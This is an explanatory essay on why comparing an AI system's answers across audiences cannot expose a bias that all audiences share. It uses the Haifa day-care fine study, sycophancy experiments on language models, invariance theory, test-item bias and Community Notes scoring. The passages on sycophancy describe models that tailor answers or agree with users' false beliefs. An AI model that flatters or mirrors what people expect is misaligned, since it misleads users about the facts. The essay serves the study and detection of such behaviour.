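# Biases shared by every audience, and how to detect them in explanations that never change with the audience

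## What agreement across audiences can show

A common way to check an explanation for bias is to see whether it changes with the person who asks. If an AI system gives conservatives one account of a tax cut and progressives another, it is fitting its answer to the listener. Giving both the same account is a good sign, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both groups share. People with very different politics, jobs and backgrounds can hold the same mistaken expectation, and comparing the explanations they receive won't reveal the mistake if every explanation repeats it. Cases where the facts went against what nearly everyone expected can help catch such errors.

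In one such case, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The fine was about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. The other four centres introduced no fine and served as a control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

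The six centres averaged 8.0 late pick-ups each per week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force, and 18.7 in the four weeks after its removal. The control centres averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same three periods.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib in 2005, questioned these numbers. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he "was not allowed to talk with the teachers". Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, responded with a follow-up at ten centres. This time they recorded each family separately and got the managers to agree to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced and stayed higher after it was removed. The follow-up is a short draft by the same two people, so it is not an independent replication, but two field studies have now found the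 rise. There is much less evidence for why lateness rose. The fine may have shown parents that nothing worse would happen to them, or it may have turned a teacher's favour into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that their data could not refute either account.

If parents, economists and teachers each asked an AI system what such a fine would do, all three groups might get the same answer, that lateness will fall because people avoid costs. Hardly anyone in the three groups would object. The prediction is false for the Haifa centres, although Gneezy and Rustichini called it "extremely plausible" and noted that researchers in criminal law and psychology commonly make it.

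An *explanation* is an answer that states what happens and why, and its *audience* is whoever asks for it or reads it. The imagined answer has *audience invariance*, meaning that its content is the same for every audience. It also contains a *shared bias*, an error that every available audience makes in the same direction. The definition is limited to available audiences because there may be a group that knows better but that nobody has thought to ask.

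*Mirroring* means giving an explanation because people expect it, whatever the facts are. *Tracking* means giving an explanation that would have been different if the relevant facts had been different. An AI system that says parking fines reduce illegal parking may well be right, but it may still be mirroring if it would have said the same in a world where fines did nothing. A system that tracks the facts can also be wrong, for instance when its data are bad.

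*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses "mirroring" to describe a model that reflects the individual user's views. Here, mirroring means reflecting what people in general expect, and *tailoring* means fitting an answer to one person or group. Tailoring that flatters is usually called sycophancy.

### The invariance test

Tailoring is the thing that a comparison of audiences can detect. With the day-care question the procedure would run like this:

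1. Fix the question and the facts that go with it (the size of the fine, how parents pay it, when the centre closes), word for word.
2. Write a baseline version with no information about the asker.
3. Write further versions that change only the asker. In some the asker is a parent, a teacher or an economist. In others the asker has no stated identity but believes that fines work, or that they backfire.
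4. Put every version to the system several times, each time in a fresh conversation, to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
5. Compare content and ignore tone. Content includes the direction of the predicted effect, the reason, the degree of confidence, and which facts the answer omits. If the versions differ from one another by more than the repeats of a single version do, the answer depends on the audience.

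In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 13 language models. They asked the models to comment on 450 short news items, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning reading. The prompts included a description of the user as one of nine American political types (from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives"), a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Each news item stayed the same across these prompts. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

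The identity label alone moved all 13 models towards the politics it suggests. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted the most, by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Human ratings of 100 comments agreed only moderately with the judges (a correlation of 0.63), so the sizes of the shifts are approximate, but judging error would be unlikely to push all 13 models the same way.

Their results also show that a test that varies only the user's stated opinions can miss tailoring, because the models that an identity label moved most tended to be the ones that a stated opinion moved least. Kimi K2.5 even leaned away from the user's stated view, so it would have seemed fairly robust in such a test. Some of the tailoring consisted of leaving facts out. When the prompt included an identity label, the share of comments that omitted one side's facts rose from 9% to 20%.

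Sycophancy affects answers to factual questions too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time in response to remarks of the form "I believe the answer is X".

However, a model may be right to change its answer if the words a tester adds to the prompt contain valid evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. For example, a teacher who writes that lateness doubled after her own centre introduced a fine has given the model a reason to answer differently. Mentioning only her job gives it almost no reason to, so that prompt is a cleaner test of whether the answer depends on the audience.

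Describing the audience in one line, such as "I am a parent", is a weaker test than giving the model a real conversation history. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people and had them rate political explanations that two models wrote with and without that history. The explanations moved towards a person's views only where the model could infer those views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. So a system may give the same explanation whether or not a user mentions being a parent, and still shift towards the views of someone it has talked with for two weeks. Passing the test shows only that the explanation doesn't change with the cues the tester tried.

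### What a pass leaves open

Even if a thorough tester finds that the answers are the same for everyone, they may still be false. Answers can be the same or different across audiences, and either kind can be true or false, which gives four possibilities.

| | The answers are true | At least one answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Same content for every audience** | The system is tracking the facts, or it is mirroring an expectation that happens to be right | Shared bias, if every audience leans towards the error: "the fine will reduce lateness", to parents, economists and teachers alike |
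| **Different content for different audiences** | Tailoring by selection: each group hears a different part of the truth | Tailoring with error: at least one group hears something false that suits it |

Passing the test rules out the bottom row. This is useful because that row contains most of what worries people about sycophancy. But passing doesn't show which of the two cells in the top row a system belongs in. Even within the top left cell, the test can't distinguish a system that tracks from one that mirrors and is there by luck. An error common to all audiences cancels out of every comparison between them, as proved in the next section, so more askers of the same kind or a finer measure of content would not help.

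The imagined day-care answer belongs in the top right cell, even though it involved no flattery. Belief in deterrence was already widespread, so the answer could reflect that belief without any parent stating it.

### Where shared errors come from

Some errors are general because they rest on *folk intuitions*, the theories about people and things that everyone applies without having studied them. One is "People avoid penalties", which is right often enough that few people check it. Expertise does not reliably remove these intuitions. When Gneezy and Rustichini reviewed the research on punishment, they found a long dispute over whether penalties reduce the punished behaviour, but no one who had considered that penalties might increase it.

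Language models can pick up folk intuitions from text, because they are first trained to predict the next word in mostly human writing. If most writers assume that penalties deter, then "the fine will reduce lateness" is a likely continuation, even though lateness rose in the Haifa study. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 findings from policy research, including the day-care fine. The models could answer that lateness would increase, decrease or not change significantly, and they were right 39% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of the prompts deliberately pushed the models towards "no effect", so a plain question might get better answers. Still, the right answer was very probably in their training data, since the day-care study is among the most cited in behavioural economics. The errors also did not look random. On surprising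 findings where the model had to choose a direction, taking the majority answer of ten attempts raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%. One of the four models, GPT-5.2, got 94.5% of those findings right, so models need not absorb the intuition at full strength.

*Dominant cultural narratives* are more local. They are stories that a society repeats until they become the normal way to explain a certain kind of event, and an outsider may not know them. The day-care study has become one. It opens the first chapter of the best-seller *Freakonomics*, as the psychologist Nick Brown notes in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. A reader comments under the post that several explanations fit the data and that the paper's catchy title picks out one. So if an AI system told every audience that parents came late more often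 because the fine let them pay for lateness instead of feeling guilty about it, it would have the result right but might still be mirroring a popular story about the cause.

Repetition gives such a story weight in the training text, and later training can add to that weight. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that models trained on human preferences overweight majority opinions and reflect a narrower range of a society's perspectives. The paper attributes this to a standard part of the training objective, a penalty that keeps the model close to the version it started from.

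That later training brings in *what raters in general find plausible*. Developers ask people to score or compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers that people prefer. A rater rarely has a day-care centre's attendance records to hand and has to go partly by how an answer sounds. Familiar and fluent text tends to strike people as truer, a well-known result in psychology, and *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2026 paper on why trained models give such uniform answers, looked for the effect in rating data. It models the score $r$ that an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives as

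$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real merit of the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model trained only on text gives to it (a stand-in for how typical it is), and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward typical text for being typical. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal scores for correctness, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one text-trained model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another.

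The same paper derives the effect of training on such scores. Among answers of equal merit, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the text-trained model. Training on approval therefore strengthens preferences the model had already learned from text. If $\gamma$ is 3, for example, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely.

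Two recent results suggest that raters deserve less blame for tailoring than they usually get. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings and found only a weak and uneven preference for answers that agree with the user. Neither result rules out raters spreading shared bias, because a rater who prefers the familiar account of why fines work is not agreeing with any particular user.

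The estimate of $\alpha$ may miss part of the problem, because the correctness scores used to match the pairs were also ratings. If the raters all believed that a fine reduces lateness, they would mark the false answer as correct, and $r_{\text{true}}$ would include their error as merit.

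## Why comparing audiences cannot reveal an error they share

### How the shared error cancels

Suppose an AI system predicts how a fine will change the number of late pick-ups per week at a day-care centre. Its answer to audience $a$ has three parts:

$$e_a = t + s + d_a$$

Here $t$ is the true change, $s$ is the shared error, which goes into every audience's answer, and $d_a$ is the slant, an extra error that only audience $a$ receives. Subtracting one audience's answer from another's gives

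$$e_a - e_b = (t + s + d_a) - (t + s + d_b) = d_a - d_b$$

The true change and the shared error have both dropped out. Comparing audiences measures slant and nothing else.

Suppose late pick-ups will actually rise by 6 a week, and the shared error is −10 because the system assumes that people avoid penalties. The slants are +1 for parents, 0 for economists and −1 for teachers. The system then gives parents a prediction of −3, economists −4 and teachers −5. A tester who compares these answers will find the slants and may get the developer to remove them. After that, the system gives every audience the same prediction of −4, which still has the wrong sign.

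A prediction of −4 fits a true change of +6 with a shared error of −10, but it also fits a true change of −4 with no error. In general, adding any number to $t$ and subtracting it from $s$ leaves every answer unchanged, so someone who has only the answers can't tell which combination is correct.

Adding audiences gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The average answer over $n$ audiences is $t + s$ plus the average slant. If the slants vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average slant has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four audiences and 0.1 for a hundred. A tester with a hundred audiences can be confident that the answer is very close to −4, which is still 10 away from the truth.

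The formula applies to mirroring as well as to tracking. If the system repeats a shared expectation of −4 whatever the facts are, $s$ is the gap between that expectation and the truth. Comparing audiences can't distinguish this mirroring from tracking with bad data, because the comparison holds the facts fixed.

The error cancels only if it is equal for everyone. Suppose the slants are gone, but economists who know the Haifa study receive only half of the shared error. They hear +1 while everyone else hears −4. The gap of 5 shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which, since the economists could be the ones with the error. A comparison can detect an error only if the error varies between audiences, and machine learning researchers have worked out how much variation is enough.

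### How much the audiences must differ

This research grew out of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposed training models on data from several *environments*, or sets of data collected under different conditions, and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them. Its example is a program that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which most cows stand on grass. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. If the share were 90% in both, grass would look as reliable as the animal's shape.

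Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, each example has a label $Y$, which is the thing to predict, and $d$ numerical features. The features combine an invariant part $X_{\text{inv}}$ with $k$ dimensions, whose relationship to the label is the same everywhere, and a misleading part $X_{\text{sp}}$ with the remaining $d-k$ dimensions. The learner sees the features and the labels but doesn't know which part is which. Two equations generate the data in environment $e$:

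$$Y = \langle w^*, X_{\text{inv}} \rangle + \epsilon$$

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

In the first equation, the label is a weighted sum of the invariant features, with weights $w^*$, plus random noise $\epsilon$. In the second, each misleading feature depends on the label, with noise $\eta^{(e)}$. The list $\mu^{(e)}$ contains one number for each misleading feature, which sets the strength of that dependence in environment $e$. The invariant features and the noise follow bell curves (hence "linear-Gaussian"), and only $\mu^{(e)}$ can differ between environments.

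Their Corollary 4.7 states that if $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, the learner can't identify the invariant part, however much data there is. This is because the learner tests a candidate set of features by checking whether they predict the label in the same way in every environment. The true invariant part passes this test. But if $\mu^{(e)}$ never changes, the environments are statistically identical, so every candidate passes, including one made up entirely of misleading features.

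Here, "identify" means to single out the invariant part by comparing environments. The corollary from Zhou and colleagues leaves open whether outside knowledge could single it out. For example, someone who already knows that grass is not part of a cow can rule out the grass without comparing photographs from two countries.

We can apply the result to audiences by treating each audience as an environment and the explanations its members have rated as the examples. The rating is the label, the invariant features are whatever makes an explanation correct, and the misleading feature is how familiar it sounds. If ratings rise with familiarity to the same degree among parents, economists and teachers, comparing the three sets of ratings won't separate familiarity from correctness.

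The theorem's model fits audience ratings only loosely, mainly because a rating is not a fact. In the model, the label depends directly on the invariant features alone. But a rater may give an explanation a high score because it sounds familiar. Familiarity would then be one of the causes of the label, with the same effect in every audience, so a method that keeps whatever is stable would keep it. In that respect, the real situation is worse than the theorem's. The theorem's exact conditions also don't carry over, because explanations are not lists of normally distributed numbers. The central step of the proof still applies, since it only requires the audiences' ratings to be statistically alike.

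Different audiences may also differ in the wrong respects. Suppose there are two misleading features, political slant and faith in penalties, and three audiences with $\mu$ equal to (1, 2), (0, 2) and (−1, 2). The audiences differ in politics but have the same faith in penalties. Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between all pairs of environments in one matrix:

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} \left(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\right)\left(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\right)^{\top}$$

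For these three audiences,

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 6 reflects the political differences, and the zero in the bottom corner means that no pair of audiences differs in its faith in penalties. A hundred more audiences with the same faith in penalties would leave that zero in place. A single sceptical audience at (0, 0.5) changes the matrix to

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 6.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

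The *rank* of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ, and the sceptics raised it from 1 to 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the rank equals $d-k$, so that the differences cover every misleading direction, the learner can identify the invariant part, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. Since $n$ environments have at most $n-1$ independent differences between them, this condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. The nine American political types that Fu and colleagues used to test for sycophancy could cover at most eight directions. They probably cover fewer, because the types were designed to capture political differences.

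Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski had earlier found the same threshold in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), which analyzed the 2019 method with unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, the method found the best invariant predictor if there were more environments than misleading dimensions, and otherwise it relied on misleading features. With too few environments, a predictor built only from misleading features could have a lower training error than the best sound one, so a developer who chose between them by training error would pick the wrong one.

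Meeting the threshold guarantees success only in principle, and missing it doesn't always mean failure. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues used 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and only 4 environments, although the rank condition called for 17. A number $\gamma$ measured how diverse the environments were, with zero meaning that the misleading features followed the label in the same way in every environment. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the learner picked out 20% of the invariant features, no better than random guessing. At $\gamma = 0.6$ it found all of them. These features were easier to sort than features in general, because each was either wholly invariant or wholly misleading.

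The less audiences differ, the more data a learner needs to make use of their differences. When the audiences differ in every misleading direction, the learner needs a sample size proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much they differ. Audiences that differ a tenth as much require a hundred times as much data, and the requirement grows without limit as their errors become alike.

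Zhou and colleagues also tested image recognition on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label. They varied how much this correlation differed across the training environments. They then compared ordinary training, which pools all the images, with invariant risk minimization. Each run used 2,000 training images. Overall accuracy is measured on images from outside the training environments, and worst-group accuracy is measured on the group of images where the model did worst.

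| Difference between environments | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\gamma = 0$) | Ordinary training | 82.0% | 54.0% |
| None ($\gamma = 0$) | Invariant risk minimization | 83.5% | 61.0% |
| Large ($\gamma = 0.8$) | Ordinary training | 92.0% | 76.0% |
| Large ($\gamma = 0.8$) | Invariant risk minimization | 94.5% | 84.0% |

With more diverse environments, worst-group accuracy rose by 23 points for the method that compares environments and by 22 points for ordinary training, which ignores them. Comparing environments therefore can't explain most of the improvement. When the difference is 0.8, colour usually agrees with the label in one environment and usually contradicts it in another, so colour becomes a poor guide even in the pooled images. The simulations are better evidence that variation between environments makes misleading features detectable,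 and the corollary itself rests on its proof.

### Test items and anchors

People who design exams and questionnaires face a similar problem. A question, or *item*, functions differently for two groups if equally able members have different chances of answering it correctly. To look for such items, a tester has to compare people of equal ability, but can usually judge their ability only from their answers to the same test.

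Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain the problem with a standard model of test answers. If $p_{jg}$ is the probability that a person of ability $\theta$ in group $g$ answers item $j$ correctly, then

$$\text{logit}\, p_{jg}(\theta) = a_j\theta + b_j + \delta_{jg}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The number $a_j$ measures how strongly the item depends on ability, $b_j$ is how easy the item is for everyone, and $\delta_{jg}$ is any extra advantage that group $g$ has on it. If the ability of everyone in group $g$ rises by $c$ and the group's advantage on each item falls by $a_j c$, the right-hand side doesn't change. The answers therefore fit the claim that the group is more able just as well as the claim that the items favour it.

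Testers solve this problem with an *anchor*, an item that they assume is fair to both groups and use to put them on a common scale. This works only if the anchor really is fair. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, all with $a_j = 1$, on which a group's true advantages are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the tester wrongly picks the fifth item as the anchor, the calculated advantages become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's average ability comes out 0.8 too high. The three fair items now look biased against the group, and the most biased item looks fair. The true and calculated values predict the same answers, so testing more people won't expose the mistake.

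Some relative facts can be established without an anchor. The fifth item favours the group by 0.8 more than the first does in either description, just as $e_a - e_b$ is the same whatever the shared error is. But if all five items favoured the group by 0.8, every difference between items would be zero, and the whole advantage would be mistaken for greater ability.

Without a trusted anchor, a statistician can assume that most items are fair and choose the scale that minimizes the total of the apparent advantages, ignoring their signs. This treats the median item as fair. It works in the example because the median advantage is 0. If the true advantages were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the two fair items would appear to disadvantage the group. Wallin and Huang point out that the method replaces the anchor with an assumption about how the bias is spread over the items.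 Applying it to audiences would mean trusting the majority view, which is wrong when the bias is shared.

Even a good anchor won't reveal an error that both groups of test-takers share. A management exam might include the statement "A fine will reduce late pick-ups", which the answer key wrongly marks as true. If equally able members of both groups agree with it equally often, $\delta_{jg}$ is zero and the item passes. The popularity of the false answer affects only $b_j$, so the item merely looks easy.

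### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses agreement between opposed audiences to decide what to publish. Users write notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful, a principle known as *bridging*.

The scoring formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$, on a scale where 1 is helpful and 0 is not:

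$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- The global term $\mu$ is the general tendency of ratings to be high or low. (It has nothing to do with the $\mu^{(e)}$ of the theorem.)
- The rater term $i_u$ is how lenient user $u$ is.
- The note term $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note after allowing for leniency and viewpoint.
- The viewpoint match $f_u \cdot f_n$ multiplies the user's position on a scale by the note's position. It is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

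A computer finds all these numbers from the ratings alone by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the first three terms as for the viewpoints, so the fit explains as much as it can through viewpoint, and a note gets a high note term, $i_n$, only if people across the scale like it. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if $i_n$ was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

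X has since added other models and filters, but the note term is still central. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, estimated it from X's public data and compared the results with which notes X had published. In 99.3% of random pairs of one published and one rejected note, the published note had the higher note term. A note's position on the viewpoint scale did not help distinguish published notes from rejected ones.

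A small example shows where a shared error goes. Take two camps of equal size, at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, whose members are all equally lenient ($i_u = 0$). Let $\mu$ be 0.3 and ignore the penalty. If the camps' average ratings of a note are $r_+$ and $r_-$, the formula gives

$$f_n = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{2}, \qquad i_n = \frac{r_+ + r_-}{2} - \mu$$

The difference between the camps determines the viewpoint term, and what they have in common goes into the note term. Here are three imaginary notes, with invented ratings:

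| Note | Camp at +1 | Camp at −1 | $f_n$ | $i_n$ | Status under the 2022 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party is to blame for the cost of childcare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Needs more ratings |
| The new fine will make parents collect their children on time (false) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Helpful |
| The new fine will make more parents late (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.10 | Not helpful |

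The formula holds back the partisan note, as its designers intended, but it also passes the false note and rejects the true one. Suppose the false note deserves a rating of 0.1 on the facts, the belief that people avoid penalties adds 0.75 in both camps, and a slight political slant adds or subtracts 0.05. The formula puts the slant into $f_n$ and the 0.75 into $i_n$, where it looks the same as real helpfulness.

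Real raters might do better than these imaginary ones if the true note linked to the Haifa study. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33. Still, Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the system, warned that notes without a strong factual basis can appeal to people "by invoking taken-for-granted ideas or assumptions".

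Modelling disagreement in more detail doesn't reveal a shared error. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people and gave each person and note a second viewpoint number. The first number matched left and right in politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Adding the second number improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model, while adding a third helped very little. So the system misses a real form of disagreement by using only one number. But a second number can only account for differences between raters, so an error that people share at every level of trust still goes into the note term.

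Meta has adopted a similar system. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, noted that community notes assume that "consensus signals can reliably approximate accuracy". The board was worried about networks of accounts that coordinate to deceive. Simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, suggest that even a small minority of bad raters can suppress helpful notes. The assumption also fails when every rater is honest but all share an error. Accurate claims can also fail to win consensus. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, observe that bridging may neglect claims that people can verify but still fight over.

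We can't tell from the original evaluation how often the system publishes shared errors. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to a random part of a survey sample and found that those people were about 26% less likely to agree with the posts in question. This is good evidence that the notes persuade readers, but a false note that fits what readers already assume might persuade them just as well.

According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a later study led by the University of California at San Diego checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, using reviewers who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. They judged 97% of the notes accurate, as *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports. So bridging can work well, at least on a subject where note writers can draw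 on a large medical literature. We can infer little from this result about subjects where hardly anyone looks up the evidence because the answer seems obvious. Specialist reviewers were also needed to establish that the notes were accurate, since the ratings would have shown the same agreement if both camps had been wrong.

### What a check has to add

Agreement provides some evidence when people have reached their views separately, but extra audiences with the same background assumptions add little. On Community Notes, the most active 1% of raters supply 23.1% of all ratings, according to Andreou and Sirivianos, so a million raters are less varied than one would expect from their number. A more even spread of opinions would not remove a shared error unless some of the new raters lacked it.

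One way to expose the shared error is to compare the answers with what actually happened. If the tester in the day-care example learns that lateness rose by 6, subtracting 6 from the original answers of −3, −4 and −5 gives errors of −9, −10 and −11. Their average, −10, is the shared error in this case, but one case can't show that the system makes the same mistake elsewhere.

The alternative is to find a source that lacks the bias, such as people who have watched what happens after a centre introduces a fine. If such a source $b$ also has no slant, its answer is $t$, and $e_a - e_b$ equals $s + d_a$. The source serves as the anchor item, and the tester needs some reason to trust it beyond the fact that it disagrees. A source with part of the bias will make the error look smaller than it is. If the source's error is −4, for example, it predicts +2, and the economists' answer of −4 appears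 to be off by 6 instead of 10.

The tester's facts must also be independent of the shared expectation. If the "true" change is the consensus of a panel that assumes penalties work, the tester subtracts $t + s$ instead of $t$, and the error cancels again.

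## Finding out what everyone already expects

To tell whether an explanation repeats a shared expectation, a tester has to know what people expect. Guessing is unreliable, partly because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It is better to ask people what they predict or find plausible before they see the result or the explanation, and to record their answers as an *expectation baseline*. But the baseline can only expose an error on a question that everyone could get wrong, which isn't always the case, because what people think is sometimes part of the answer.

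### Questions that people's responses help to settle

If an AI system tells every audience that "Send me the file" sounds ruder than "Could you send me the file?", it is repeating what people generally think, and it is right to do so. Whether a phrase sounds polite is a *response-dependent question*, meaning that people's responses partly determine the correct answer. For example, if nobody could ever find a joke funny, it is a bad joke, and people haven't misjudged it. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge*, a set of notes on the philosopher Crispin Wright, lists "humorous", "fashionable" and "nauseating" as response-dependent concepts.

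A match between opinion and fact doesn't show which depends on which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* illustrates this with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. On a common view, Socrates' order applies to shape and Euthyphro's to colour, so a table is square however it looks, but it is red because of how it looks to normal observers in good light.

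One way to test whether the answer to a question depends on what people believe is to imagine that everyone changed their mind about it while everything else stayed the same. "Could you send me the file?" would be rude if everyone began to hear it as an insult. But the attendance records in Haifa would still show a rise in lateness even if everyone became convinced that the fine had reduced it. The test needs care when a belief has effects. Depositors who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and bring it down, but they can still be wrong about why it failed.

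| Question | Do people's responses fix the answer? | Role of the shared expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Does this email sound polite? | Yes, the responses of people like its recipient | Part of the answer |
| Will the fine reduce lateness? | No | Can be wrong |
| Did the fine make parents feel less guilty about being late? | Only the parents' own feelings do | Can be wrong |
| Is this shell money? | Yes, if a community accepts it as money | Part of the answer in that community |
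| Was the fine fair? | Philosophers disagree | Record it, but don't count it for or against the explanation |

The last two rows are less clear than the others. Hindriks argues in *Acceptance-Dependence* that standard accounts of response-dependence don't fit concepts such as money, which depend on what people accept rather than on how things strike them. Moral values are the most controversial case in the encyclopedia's article. A tester takes a side in that dispute by treating a shared moral view as an error, or as correct because people share it.

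Even on a response-dependent question, a popular answer can be wrong. Wright counts only judgements made under good conditions, which excludes those made by a colour-blind observer or in a dim room. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, adds that these conditions need their own definition and can't simply be whatever produces the right answer. A tester can apply the same rule by writing down whose responses count, and in what setting, before collecting any, since American raters, for example, are poor judges of whether an email will sound polite in Osaka.

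People can also be wrong about one another's responses. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. The public often underestimated support for climate action and overestimated what other people were doing about it. The level of support depends entirely on people's attitudes, but an AI system that gave the common guess about it would still repeat an error.

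### Recording the baseline

For a question with an independent answer, such as the one about the day-care fine, the tester can build the baseline like this:

1. Describe the situation without its outcome and ask for a prediction. Will late pick-ups fall, stay about the same or rise, and by how much?
2. Then ask for the reason, in the person's own words. A list of possible reasons would suggest explanations that some people wouldn't have thought of.
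3. Ask whether the person has heard of the case, and analyse those who have separately. There may be many of them for a study that opens a best-seller.
4. Ask other people the same question in different words or with a different example, in case the expectation depends on the phrasing.
5. Repeat this in several populations that differ in schooling, language and experience of the matter, and not just in politics.
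6. Record the share of each population that gave each prediction and each reason.

The timing matters because people who know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. Asking people what share of others will give each answer takes little extra effort and is useful later in the search for informed dissent. The climate surveys show that those guesses can't replace people's own predictions.

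The spread of answers is as important as the most common one. If 95% of people predict that lateness will fall, the tester has found a shared expectation. If 45% predict a fall, 30% no change and 25% a rise, there is hardly any shared expectation to mirror. The sample has to be large enough to tell these cases apart. When a share $p$ of a population holds a view, the share in a random sample of $n$ people has a standard error of

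$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If half the population holds a view, the standard error of a sample's estimate is 5 percentage points with 100 people and 11 with 20. The estimate is usually within two standard errors of the true figure, so an estimate from 20 people can be 20 points off.

The tester then marks each claim in the explanation that the baseline already contains. Suppose 160 of 200 people predict that lateness will fall, and 140 of them say that parents will want to avoid the cost. An AI system writes that lateness will fall, that parents will want to avoid the cost, and that the effect will fade after a month. The tester marks the first two claims because they add nothing to the common answer, but leaves the third unmarked because only three people mentioned fading. The number of people who must volunteer a claim for it to count as common is somewhat arbitrary, so the tester should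 fix it before reading the explanation.

A marked claim may well be true, since common expectations often are. But the system could have produced it without any information about day-care centres, so it isn't evidence of tracking. The unmarked claim about fading is not in the baseline, though it could still be a guess. To see whether the system can depart from the baseline when the facts do, the tester needs cases where most people are wrong, which the next section covers.

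### Asking a language model instead

Surveys cost money, and a language model can simulate a thousand respondents in an afternoon, but its answers may not resemble those of real people. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used three tasks to test whether nine models and 100 people per task see connections that the evidence doesn't support.

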